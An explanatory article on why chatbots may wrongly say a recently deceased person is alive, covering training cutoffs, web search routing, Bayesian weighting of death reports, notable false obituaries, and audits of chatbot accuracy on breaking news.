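# How language models weigh reports of recent deaths against what they learned in training

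## Why a chatbot may not know that someone has died

On 5 November 2025, about 36 hours after the death of former US vice president Dick Cheney, the columnist Gary Abernathy asked OpenAI's ChatGPT what day Cheney had died. ChatGPT replied that Cheney was still alive, as Abernathy recounts in *I asked ChatGPT what day Dick Cheney died*.

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns to produce text from an enormous collection of existing text. The collection ends at some date, and a model with no other information will describe anyone who died after that date as living. Most chatbots can now search the web, which often fixes the problem. But they do not always search, and when they do, the model still has to combine one new report with what it learned from years of older text that describes the person as alive.

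### What a model learns, and until when

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, usually many billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the main stage of training, the model takes a passage from its training text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that follows. The penalty is zero if *p* was 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. After each batch of passages, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

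A model trained on thousands of passages about Dick Cheney learns to favour continuations that fit them, such as that he was born in 1941 and was vice president under George W. Bush. It writes about him in the present tense because the training text was full of present-tense sentences about him, not because anyone recorded that he was alive.

A second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, describes both stages for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and lists its training data as public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. For the older Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying that the public part of the training data was information on the internet "as of March 2025". Anthropic collects some of this public data with a web crawler, a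 program that visits and copies pages.

Parametric knowledge is what a model can recall from training alone. Developers measure it with closed-book tests, in which the model can't look anything up. In one such test, Anthropic asked its models factual questions on 41 subjects and marked each answer right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than its predecessor and slightly more wrong ones. When a model is asked whether someone who died after its training text ends is still alive, the best closed-book response is to decline to answer, but the training text makes the model more likely to give a fluent wrong answer.

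Two dates describe the limits of a model's knowledge of recent events. The training cutoff is the date after which the training data contains nothing. The reliable cutoff is the date up to which the developer considers the model's knowledge, in Anthropic's words, "most extensive and reliable". It is never later than the training cutoff and can be months earlier. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was trained on data up to July 2025, but its reliable cutoff is the end of January 2025.

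Such a gap likely exists because text about an event keeps accumulating for years. News reports come first, followed by encyclopedia edits, retrospectives and passing mentions in articles about other subjects. Training data collected up to July includes only the earliest small part of what will be written about that spring. A few recent obituaries may then have little influence on the model compared with decades of earlier coverage. April 2025 falls between Haiku 4.5's two dates, so the training data may include news of a death that month, and the model may still answer as though the person were alive.

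### The gap in late 2026

New models have much later cutoffs, but providers keep the old ones running. Anthropic publishes its Claude apps' system prompts, the standing instructions it places before each conversation. *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) includes a version dated 9 November 2026 that still gives January 2025 as the reliable cutoff. *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), updated the same day, gives the end of May 2025 for that larger model. According to those prompts, Opus 4.6 remains available for people who prefer it or want to continue work they began with it.

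The cutoffs of the company's newer models are much closer to the present. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both cutoffs of that model, which was released on 1 September. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who tracks changes to the prompts, reports finding the same date in the model's instructions. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for all four current models, including Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2.

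OpenAI and Google each publish one knowledge cutoff for a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff as 30 April 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks software versions. Box, which offers the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in its own products, lists that model's cutoff as 16 February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is the most explicit about how uneven a cutoff can be. It gives the cutoff as March 2026 but says that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, the cutoff for the Gemini 3 family as a whole.

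| Model | Reliable cutoff | Training cutoff | Full months from reliable or sole cutoff to 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | End of January 2025 | July 2025 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | End of May 2025 | August 2025 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | End of June 2026 | June 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 (sole date) | – | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 (sole date) | – | 7 |
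| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (sole date); January 2025 in some domains | – | 8, or 22 in some domains |

Cheney died on 3 November 2025, after both cutoffs of Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so neither model can recall his death. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra probably can, because their cutoffs are well after that date. The published dates for Gemini 3.8 Flash do not show whether it can. All these cutoff dates are approximate. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists Haiku 4.5 at February 2025, a month later than the date in the model's own prompt.

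Even a new model's training data is already months old at launch. Google's *Gemini models* gives a training cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google launched on 18 November 2025, two weeks after Dick Cheney died. The gap between cutoff and launch was shorter for Fable 5.1, at about two months.

People keep using older models long after that because of cost and habit. OpenAI left out free and logged-out users when it introduced GPT-5.6 Sol to ChatGPT in July 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Google announced in September 2026 that it would keep serving its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users until further notice. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the latest cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash to June and September 2025, so both models almost certainly finished training before Cheney's death. Claude users can also switch models partway through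 a conversation, so one conversation may contain answers from models with two different cutoffs.

### What retrieval adds

The context is everything a model reads when it answers: instructions, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents, which are usually fetched by web search. The model produces its answer token by token from the context and the parameters together. An obituary in the context can therefore change the answer without changing the parameters. The effect lasts only while the obituary stays in the context. When another user asks the same question in a new conversation, the model starts again from the same parameters, which do not include the death.

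A provider can also write news into the context by hand. Haiku 4.5's system prompt has a paragraph about Anthropic's suspension of two newer models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and it includes a statement that this notice is the model's only source for the events. Software also inserts the current date into the prompt. Without a date in its context, a model has little evidence of whether its training data ended last month or two years ago.

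Search is separate from the model and isn't always available. OpenAI lists it among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports, separately from the knowledge cutoff. Users can turn it on or off in Claude's apps, and Anthropic says an organisation's administrator can disable it for developers. The same model may therefore report a death correctly in one product but not in another.

A report of a death may contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict, in which the context supports one answer and the model's parametric knowledge supports another. If the training text was correct when it was written but is now out of date, the model should follow the report. If the report is false or concerns somebody else with the same name, the model should keep to what it learned. Both situations can give the model much the same input, a page announcing the death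 of a person whom the training data describes as living.

### Why deaths are a special case

Models miss many kinds of changes that happen after their training cutoffs, such as ministers resigning, companies merging and prices moving. Deaths are harder for them than most of these, though this claim is based on how training and news work, not on any experiment comparing deaths with other events.

A person is either alive or dead, so an answer that treats a dead person as living is wrong, and so are any details that depend on it, such as the person's age or current job. By contrast, an answer that uses last year's inflation figure may still be roughly right, because this year's figure may be close to it.

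Death is also irreversible, which ought to make the evidence easier to interpret. A politician can lose an office and win it back, so an article about who holds the office is only useful with a date, but a correct report of a death stays true. Ten thousand articles from 2024 that mention Cheney as a living person do not contradict a November 2025 report of his death, because all of them can be true. A model that goes by the volume of text will still treat him as alive.

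Deaths are also harder to plan for than elections, which follow a calendar. Anthropic's prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both include the result of the November 2024 US presidential election as a fixed entry, and a provider knows roughly when such an entry will need revision. It cannot keep a similar list for deaths, because many are sudden and most are of people no provider would think to include. Age and illness do give some warning, as with Cheney, who was 84.

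Writers seldom state that a living person is alive; they just use the present tense. A model's evidence that someone is alive is therefore mostly years of such sentences and the absence of an obituary. That absence is good evidence that a former vice president was alive up to the cutoff, since the death would have been widely reported. It is weak evidence for a retired scientist whose death might draw only one notice in a local paper, even for the years the training data covers. It is no evidence that either of them is alive after the cutoff.

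Finally, false reports of celebrity deaths are common, and so are the articles that debunk them. A model trained on both has learned from many cases where it was right to disbelieve a startling death report. ChatGPT gave Abernathy this explanation, blaming viral posts and memes. The suspicion is generally reasonable, but a model is mistaken if it treats a death's absence from its training data as a sign of a hoax, because a real death after the training cutoff would be absent too.

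### Two errors and six steps

A model can deny a real death, as ChatGPT did with Cheney's, or announce a false one. Denial misleads the person asking and may lead them to doubt accurate news. It can also hurt bereaved relatives. A false announcement can distress people who know the supposed victim and spread the rumour further. No simple rule prevents both errors, because always following the latest document will make a model repeat hoaxes, while always relying on its training will make it deny every death after its cutoff.

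Between the question and the final answer there are six points at which either error can enter:

1. The system decides whether to search. A question such as "What day did she die?" takes a death for granted, while "How old is he?" gives no hint that anything has changed.
2. If a search runs, the model has to judge what kind of text came back. It may be a news report, a satire, a rumour, a page about a namesake or an old profile that predates the death.
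3. The model weighs that text against its parametric knowledge, including how likely the death was before any report arrived and how trustworthy the source is.
4. The provider's rules apply. Some concern claims about real people, and others tell the model what to do about events after its cutoff, for example to neither confirm nor deny what it cannot check.
5. The model answers, and has to choose how much certainty to express and whether to give a source or a date.
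6. The user may object or bring a new link, and the model either holds its answer or revises it.

The early steps limit the later ones. If no search runs and the user supplies no report, the model has nothing to weigh in the third step, and the best it can do is say that its information may be out of date. A model can also fail after the early steps succeed. It can find a reliable obituary, read it correctly and report the death, then withdraw the answer two messages later because the user insists that the person is alive.

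## How far a death report should change a belief

A model that retrieves an obituary of someone its training data describes as living can give the obituary too little or too much weight. Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, determines the right weight. The model's answers can be more or less confident than the rule supports even if the model never does the calculation.

The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The rule is then:

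posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the new evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so odds of 0.25 give a probability of 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

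The prior probability that a person has died depends mainly on how long ago they were last known to be alive and how likely someone of their age is to die in that time.

### Two men and the same report

*United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives a man who has just turned 84 an 8.2% chance of dying within a year, and a man who has just turned 85 a 9.1% chance. Suppose a man turned 84 on the day of a model's reliable cutoff, and a user asks about him 14 months later. The probability that he survived a full year at the first rate and two months at the second is 0.9177 × 0.9094^(1/6), or about 90.3%. The chance that he has died is therefore 9.7%, and the prior odds of his death are 0.107.

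For a man who turned 31 on the same day, both yearly rates are just under 0.2%. The chance that he has died is 0.22%, and the odds are 0.0022.

Suppose a major news agency reports the death, and its report has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The older man's odds of having died become 1,070 to 1, and the younger man's about 22 to 1. An anonymous social media post might have a ratio of only 3. The table gives the results, with a woman of 31 for comparison.

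| Person | Chance of death before any report | After an agency report (ratio 10,000) | After an anonymous post (ratio 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 84 | 9.7% | 99.9% | 24% |
| Man of 31 | 0.22% | 95.6% | 0.65% |
| Woman of 31 | 0.10% | 91% | 0.29% |

After the agency report, the chance that the older man is alive is about one in 1,070, low enough to treat his death as settled. For the younger man the chance is one in 23, high enough to justify looking for a second source. The anonymous post should make a model look further if it is about the older man, but it is almost certainly false if it is about the younger man.

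The ratio of 10,000 is an illustration, but it isn't generous. An agency that covers 100,000 living people and reports nearly every death among them would have to announce about ten false deaths every 14 months to have a ratio that low. The choice of ratio matters far more for the younger man. With a ratio of 1,000, the older man's probability of being dead is still 99%, while the younger man's falls to 69%.

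The choice of life table matters much less. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 death rates, gives prior odds of death of 0.109 and 0.0026. After the agency report, the probabilities of death are 99.9% and 96.3%.

The length of the gap has a larger effect. In December 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 is 22 months past its reliable cutoff, and Claude Fable 5.1 is only five. The chance that a man who turned 84 at a model's cutoff has since died is 15% for the older model's gap and 3.5% for the newer one's. So two models can correctly start from different priors about the same person, given what each could have learned.

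A life table gives averages by age and sex, but a model's training data often includes more about a person. If the last articles in that data describe a politician entering a hospice, the prior should be far higher than 9.7%. Wealth and good medical care should lower it.

### What a question or an empty search adds

When Abernathy asked ChatGPT what day Cheney had died, the question was evidence that Cheney was dead. People usually ask for the date of a death when the person has died, although they also ask after a hoax or when they have confused two people. Suppose the question is 50 times more likely if the man is dead than if he is alive. The 84-year-old's odds of being dead then rise from 0.107 to 5.4, a probability of 84%, before the model runs any search. The 31-year-old's probability rises only to 10%. A model that can't search should not assure the user that the older man is alive.

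If a search then finds a report of the death, the user's question and the report may not be independent evidence. The user may have asked because of that report, and a false report would prompt the same question as a true one.

The absence of a death report can also be evidence, but only if someone searched for one. Without a search, whether the man is dead or alive, the context will contain no report of his death, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 0.107.

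How much an empty search should lower the probability of death depends on how reliably a search would find the death. Suppose it finds 99% of deaths among people as prominent as the 84-year-old. An empty result is then about 100 times less likely if he is dead than if he is alive, and the probability that he is dead drops from 9.7% to 0.1%. For a retired scientist of the same age, whose death a search might find only 30% of the time, the probability drops only to 7%. Even for a famous person, an empty search is weak evidence that they didn't die in the last hour, because reports may not have appeared yet.

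Knowing that someone was alive on a specific recent date tells a model more than a search that finds no report of their death. If the person gave a live interview last week, they could only have died since then, however old the model's training data is.

### How death reports go wrong

The likelihood ratio depends on the particular report and its circumstances, because even a reliable outlet can publish a false report. News organisations write obituaries of famous people in advance and sometimes release them by accident. Radio France Internationale accidentally published as many as 100 in 2020. Such an obituary is hard for a model to detect as a mistake, because the outlet and web address are genuine and a professional wrote the text. The best clue is that no other outlet has reported the death.

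Other false reports contain signs that they are wrong. In 2018 a website impersonating ABC News reported the death of the actor Pamela Anderson, and its address could have exposed the hoax. In 2016 the BBC's website reported that the British comedian Bill Bailey had died, but gave the wrong age. Bailey later suggested that the BBC had confused him with a disc jockey of the same name in Kentucky. A model can catch some of these mistakes by comparing the age and occupation in a report with what it learned in training, so that knowledge remains useful even when it is out of date.

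Checking with a source does not always catch a false report. In February 2015 the news agency AFP reported the death of Martin Bouygues, the head of a French industrial conglomerate, who was alive. According to The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, AFP had received a tip and asked a local reporter to check it. The reporter phoned the mayor of a neighbouring village, who confirmed the death, said when it had happened and gave a quote about local people's shock. The mistake came from a misunderstanding between the two, according to Inquirer's *AFP apologizes to French industrialist after death reported* (2015). AFP withdrew the report, apologised to Bouygues and his family and began an internal investigation.

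False reports are especially likely when the person is close to death. In January 2011 a gunman shot the US congresswoman Gabrielle Giffords in the head, and NPR announced that she had died, but she survived. Dick Meyer, an NPR editor, explains in WNYC Studios' *The Rush to Report* that two sources had wrongly confirmed the death. A head wound makes death much more probable, so the prior odds should be high. But it also makes a mistaken report much more probable if the victim is alive, so the likelihood ratio should be lower than for a routine obituary.

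Denials need the same treatment, because a denial can be wrong or can stop being true within hours. When AFP and several other outlets reported in June 2009 that President Omar Bongo of Gabon was dead, the country's prime minister denied it, but officials confirmed the death later that day. In 2019, the son of the rapper Bushwick Bill correctly denied a report that his father had died, but the rapper died that evening.

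### Why ten pages may be one report

If ten independent posts each have a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio is 3¹⁰, or 59,049. That would raise the probability that the 31-year-old is dead from 0.22% to 99%. If nine of the posts are copies of the first, the combined ratio is still 3 and the probability is 0.65%. A model that counts posts without checking where they came from can confuse these two cases.

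In general, each report multiplies the odds that the person has died by its likelihood ratio given the earlier reports. A site that copies any death story it finds will copy a false one as readily as a true one, so its copy has a ratio of 1 once the original exists. An outlet that phones the family before publishing adds evidence, even if it first heard the news from the original story.

Lead Stories' fact-check *Personal assistant to celebrities like Tanya Tucker, Kid Rock, Nikki Sixx* (April 2026) traced nearly identical stories to one international network of websites and Facebook pages. Each story reported that a celebrity's long-serving assistant had died at 30. The assistant never existed, and versions about celebrities who live on different continents, including Prince William, used the same photograph. A search might return a dozen of these pages, but together they would be little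 more evidence of a death than one page. Lead Stories also found no news articles about the supposed deaths, although missing coverage is weaker evidence against an assistant's death than it would be against Prince William's.

Reputable institutions repeat each other too. In November 2025 the Pro Football Hall of Fame announced the death of the former Detroit Lions player Lem Barney, citing media sources associated with the team. NFL.com published an obituary after the Hall's announcement. According to NFL.com's *Pro Football Hall of Fame apologizes after incorrectly announcing death*, the *Detroit Free Press* then spoke to Barney's son, who said that his father was alive. The Hall admitted that it had been unable to confirm the news independently. A model that found both the announcement and the obituary would have had two sources that are normally reliable on deaths in football, both repeating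 the same mistake.

The dependence between reports is harder to see when an outlet claims to have checked. After NPR reported that Giffords had died, CNN repeated the claim and quickly added that it had confirmed the death itself, according to 6abc, a Philadelphia television station. On Fox News, the anchor Bret Baier cited NPR and a source of his own. These apparently separate confirmations were all wrong, perhaps because the same rumour had reached several people in the same few minutes. The former CBS anchor Dan Rather said the pressure to match a rival's report was immediate and almost crushing.

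One person in a position to know should outweigh several who are passing on what they heard. When NPR wrongly reported Giffords's death, those closest to the events did better. The journalism institute Poynter (2012) recalls that two AP reporters stayed sceptical of NPR's story and that no local outlet in Arizona reported the death. MPR News' *More gaffes revealed in incorrect Giffords report* (2011) describes NPR insisting that its two sources should be trusted over Giffords's mother, who was outside the operating room.

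### What editors require

News agencies have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI developers have. Some of their general sourcing rules, which cover deaths along with other news, come close to Bayes' rule. Reuters' *Standards & Values* tells journalists that two or more sources are better than one, and that they should weigh an unnamed source's track record, position and motive, all of which affect the likelihood ratio. It also tells them to check further if something sounds wrong, which uses the prior.

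AP (2024) requires more than one source when the sources are anonymous, and reporters must hold a story while they seek confirmation. It allows a rare exception for an authoritative figure whose information is so detailed that nobody could question its accuracy. The mayor in the Bouygues case shows why relying on detail is risky, since a person who has misunderstood a question can still answer it in detail. NPR's stricter procedure for news of this kind required a senior editor to join the decision, but the newscast team skipped that step. Meyer said afterwards that two sources are not enough for a death and that "you need absolute authority."

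The May 2024 version of Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons covers anyone born in the past 115 years unless a reliable source has confirmed their death. It bars editors from using blogs and social media posts as sources about a living person unless that person wrote them. It also warns of circular reporting, in which a news outlet copies a claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the outlet to support that claim.

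| | AP | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Who establishes the death | The agency's own reporters, from people or documents | A reliable published source |
| Number of sources | More than one if they are anonymous, with rare exceptions | One reliable source can be enough |
| While the death is unconfirmed | Reporters hold the story and seek confirmation | Editors treat the person as living |

A chatbot with web search is in much the same position as a Wikipedia editor. It cannot phone the family or the hospital, so it depends on other people's checks and inherits their mistakes. An editor who followed the policy carefully could have cited NFL.com's obituary of Barney and still been wrong. But the chatbot usually has to answer within seconds, while an editor can wait until the next day to update an article.

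### Calibration and predictable changes of mind

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence in its claims and how often those claims are true. If a model assigns a probability of 95% to each of 1,000 reported deaths, about 950 of them should be real and about 50 false, so one mistake does not show poor calibration.

A good model must change its estimate a lot when the evidence is strong, and still be right as often as its confidence implies. Calibration alone is not enough. A model that ignored every report and gave each 84-year-old man in the earlier example a 9.7% chance of being dead would be well calibrated across all such men, but no use to someone asking whether a particular man had died.

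A second test concerns how beliefs change over time. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, and a rational reasoner's probabilities have this property. If D is the death and R is a search that finds a report, then:

P(D) = P(R) × P(D given R) + P(not R) × P(D given not R)

The left side is the belief before the search. The right side is the average of the two possible beliefs after the search, weighted by how likely each is.

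In the earlier example of the prominent man of 84, the model starts with a 9.7% probability that he is dead. Suppose a search would find a report of his death 99% of the time if he were dead, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 10,000. The search then has a 9.6% chance of finding a report, which would raise the probability of death to 99.9%, and a 90.4% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 0.1%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is 9.7%, the same as the starting probability.

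In this example, the model can predict that the probability will most likely fall. But it cannot expect its belief to move in either direction on average, because the frequent small falls and the occasional large rise cancel out. The common summary of this property, that a rational reasoner cannot predict which way its next update will go, is therefore slightly too strong.

This gives a practical way to detect a model that is too sure people are alive. Suppose a model assigns each of 1,000 such men a 0.1% probability of being dead, then searches for all of them. It will find that nearly 100 have died, and the average probability it assigns will rise to almost 10%. Anyone with a life table could have predicted the rise, so the model should have started higher. Researchers can look for this kind of drift without knowing which men are dead, because they only need the model's probabilities before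 and after the search. A model can pass this test and still be badly informed, because there is no drift if its probabilities never change.

### When the two errors have different costs

A false announcement and a false denial do not do equal harm, and the difference should affect what a model tells the user. Suppose it has to state flatly that the person is dead or that the person is alive. If *p* is the probability of death, *F* the harm of announcing a false death and *M* the harm of denying a real one, the model should announce the death when:

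*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false announcement is 20 times as harmful as a false denial, the threshold is 95.2%. After the agency report, the probability of death is above that for both men in the earlier example, though only just for the 31-year-old, at 95.6%. If a false announcement is 50 times as harmful, the threshold rises to 98%, and the model should no longer state the younger man's death as plain fact.

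The model still shouldn't call him alive. It can instead name the agency, give the date of the report and say that it has found no second source. If the report is false, this answer does much less harm than stating the death as fact, and if the report is true, it still gives the user nearly everything they need. AP's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* describes a similar rule for AP journalists, who must attribute disputable facts that they did not witness, gather or confirm themselves.

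The probability that the younger man is dead stays at 95.6% however much distress a mistake would cause. A model that lowers its belief out of caution counts the same harm twice, once when it judges the report and again when it chooses its words. It will also start from too low a probability when a second agency confirms the death.

Wikipedia's policy shows how far a rule about what to write can reasonably differ from a belief. A man last recorded alive on his 100th birthday, two years ago, has only a 39% chance of still being alive, by the Social Security Administration's figures. Wikipedia's editors nevertheless treat him as living until a reliable source confirms his death. That makes sense for an encyclopedia, because a false statement about a living person can do lasting harm and waiting does little harm. But if a chatbot relies on the same presumption to tell a user confidently that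 the man is alive, it will be wrong about six times in ten.

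## Deciding whether to search

Most chatbots could avoid that mistake by looking the man up, but they search for only some questions. Search routing is the automatic decision about whether to search and which model handles the question.

### From question to search

Either a separate program or the language model decides whether to search. With the search tool that Anthropic offers developers, the model decides. It requests a search by generating a short text in a set format that contains the query. Anthropic's servers run the query and add the results to the context. The model then searches again or writes its answer.

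AI companies do not disclose how routing works in their chat apps, and the details probably change constantly. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), an article by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, describes automated systems that use signals from the prompt and its context. Likely signals include words such as "today" and "latest" and mentions of recent events.

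The model's confidence is another likely signal for whether to search, but it is a poor one for deaths. Confidence can separate facts the model learned well from facts it learned badly, but the model will answer a question about a famous politician just as fluently if he died last week.

Even for ordinary facts, models are poor judges of when they need to search. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to describe 500 subjects taken from real chat logs. Each model answered without search, with compulsory search, and when free to choose whether to search. The table shows scores for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

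| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Questions searched when it decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 30% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 100% |

Mistral's model never searched, although searching would have raised its score a lot. Searching made almost no difference to GPT-5.5's average score, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. If GPT-5.5 had searched only when doing so gave a better answer, it could have scored 0.94 while searching on 39% of questions. No real method of deciding when to search could do that well, and part of the improvement is luck, since GPT-5.5's answers vary from one run to the next.

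Searching can also make a good answer worse. GPT-OSS-120B did well without search on 150 of the 500 subjects. Requiring it to search lowered its score on 32% of those and raised it on 44% of the other 350. But a model could have learned about most of these subjects in training. It can't answer well about a death after its cutoff without searching, so the case for searching is much stronger for such deaths than these averages suggest.

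Wu and colleagues also trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activations whether it needed a search. The classifiers were generally more accurate than the model's own reports. Such classifiers might help with facts the model has only partly learned, but they can't detect a death that was missing from its training data. At best they could learn that questions about whether someone is alive usually need a search.

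### What a search costs

In 2025 Anthropic charged developers $10 per 1,000 searches, so a billion searches would cost $10 million. The developer also pays for the retrieved text, which counts as input when the model first reads it and again in every later turn of the conversation. Each search also delays the answer. Even a large provider therefore has a reason to skip searches it considers unnecessary.

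At one cent per search, the cost of preventing an error depends on the person and the question. In the earlier example, a man of 84 had a 9.7% chance of having died in the 14 months since the model's cutoff, and a search would find 99% of such deaths. If users ask how old such men are, about one search in ten prevents an answer that treats a dead man as living, so each error prevented costs about 10 cents. For men of 31, preventing one such error takes about 460 searches, or $4.60. If the user instead asks what day the 84-year-old died, the chance that he is dead is already 84% before the search, and nearly every search is worth the money.

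A router could use this arithmetic, because a model can usually supply a public figure's year of birth and the software has access to today's date. No company has said that its router does this.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen," denied that the United States had invaded Venezuela, and suggested that the confusion came from sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, or mistaking sanctions and rhetoric for military action. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered that the premise was "not supported by credible reporting or official records" and that sensational claims about it probably came from misinformation. The cognitive scientist Gary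 Marcus, whom Wired consulted, wrote in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google got it right.

CJR calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". That assessment is too generous, since the same answer flatly denied that any such invasion had happened. The answer also made a claim about current news that only a search could support, when major outlets had already reported the capture.

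Wired called the failures "expected behavior" because a model's knowledge stops at its cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT Barrett used. The Tow Center disagreed, concluding that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when to search. When the center repeated Wired's prompt on 5 January, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the cutoff alone cannot explain the first answer.

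Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave Wired a different explanation, saying that the system had flagged the query as "likely fraud". The Tow Center interprets this to mean that something in the question's wording or circumstances led the system to use less computing power on it, so the answer may have relied on old data. If so, the routing error was to assign the question too little computing power, and a system that searches by default could make the same error.

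The Tow Center's retest compares answers from two days, so it can't show exactly what went wrong on the first. By 5 January there was far more coverage to find. Marcus tried ChatGPT only a couple of hours after Barrett, found the error gone, and guessed that OpenAI had patched it. ChatGPT might also have answered differently by chance. But under each of these explanations, the product could have found the news on 3 January and didn't, which is the Tow Center's main point.

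Wired's description fits a language model without search. The Tow Center was judging the products companies sell, and called the failure a "product defect". OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT will choose when to search based on the question, and Perplexity promises content from the web in real time. Those features are meant for plain questions about the biggest news story of the day, so the Tow Center has the better argument, especially about Perplexity. Wired's advice to remember that chatbots may be out of date is sensible, but users can't see that a router has classed their question as fraud.

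The same fault may explain why ChatGPT denied Dick Cheney's death two months earlier, when any ordinary search would have found the news.

### How accurate chatbots are when they do search

With search switched on, chatbots are now good at questions about the day's news. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, a Stanford-led audit, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked each of six chatbots 2,100 questions over 14 days in February 2026. An AI model wrote the questions, each with five possible answers, from BBC News articles published the same day in six languages. Accuracy ranged from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

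Search accounted for much of the chatbots' accuracy. On the English questions they scored 89–97% with search and 51–61% without it, where guessing would give 20%. Having five options to choose from also helped. When the researchers compared formats on one day in April, average accuracy fell from 87% with the options to about 71% when the chatbots had to answer in their own words.

Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause and attributed 71.5% to retrieval. In 38.8% of the wrong answers, the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7% it had used details from a different source on the same subject. The chatbot overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs in only 8.2%. That figure may not apply to reports of deaths, because few news questions require a model to accept something that its training text contradicts thousands of times.

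The audit also provides little evidence about how chatbots decide whether to search. Its category for failed retrieval includes both searches that found the wrong material and cases where the chatbot retrieved nothing. Every question stated the date and asked for a specific detail from the news, both strong cues to search that are missing from a question like "How old is he?"

### Questions that assume a death

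A date can be a correct answer to "What day did she die?" only if the woman is dead. A model has to check that premise before it answers, and it can err by accepting a false premise or rejecting a true one.

Suzgun and colleagues tested the first of these errors with 100 English questions per chatbot, each with one detail changed. One question asked who made up the group of six survivors of an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. One option copied the BBC article's description of the nine people who had died, so a chatbot that matched the words without checking the premise would have listed the dead as survivors. The correct option was that the question gave too little information to answer.

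The table compares accuracy in the main audit with the results of this test. The false-premise scores come from the audit and from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the audit by two of its authors.

| Chatbot | Accuracy in the main audit | Accuracy with a false premise | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | not tested | not tested |
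| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-5 scored barely above the 17% expected from guessing among six options. Grok 4 detected fewer false premises than Claude but chose the right answer more often, because its searches often found the true facts anyway. For a question about a death, detecting the false premise probably matters more, because if the person is alive, that is the main thing the user needs to know.

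According to the researchers, chatbots accept the user's version of events and then look for material that fits it. A model that searches for a living woman's name together with "date of death" is likely to find hoaxes and obituaries of other people with the same name, and to miss an interview she gave last week. Searching for her name and recent news would be a fairer test of whether she has died.

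In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found that search can also make models more likely to answer questions they should decline. They gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of which had no proper answer, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" With search, accuracy on the answerable half rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of false-premise questions that models correctly declined to answer fell from 69.6% to 60.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. The average for the other eight fell from about 68% to 64%, and two of them improved slightly. Models declined more often when a retrieved page contradicted the premise, so a fact-check of a death hoax should help if the search finds it.

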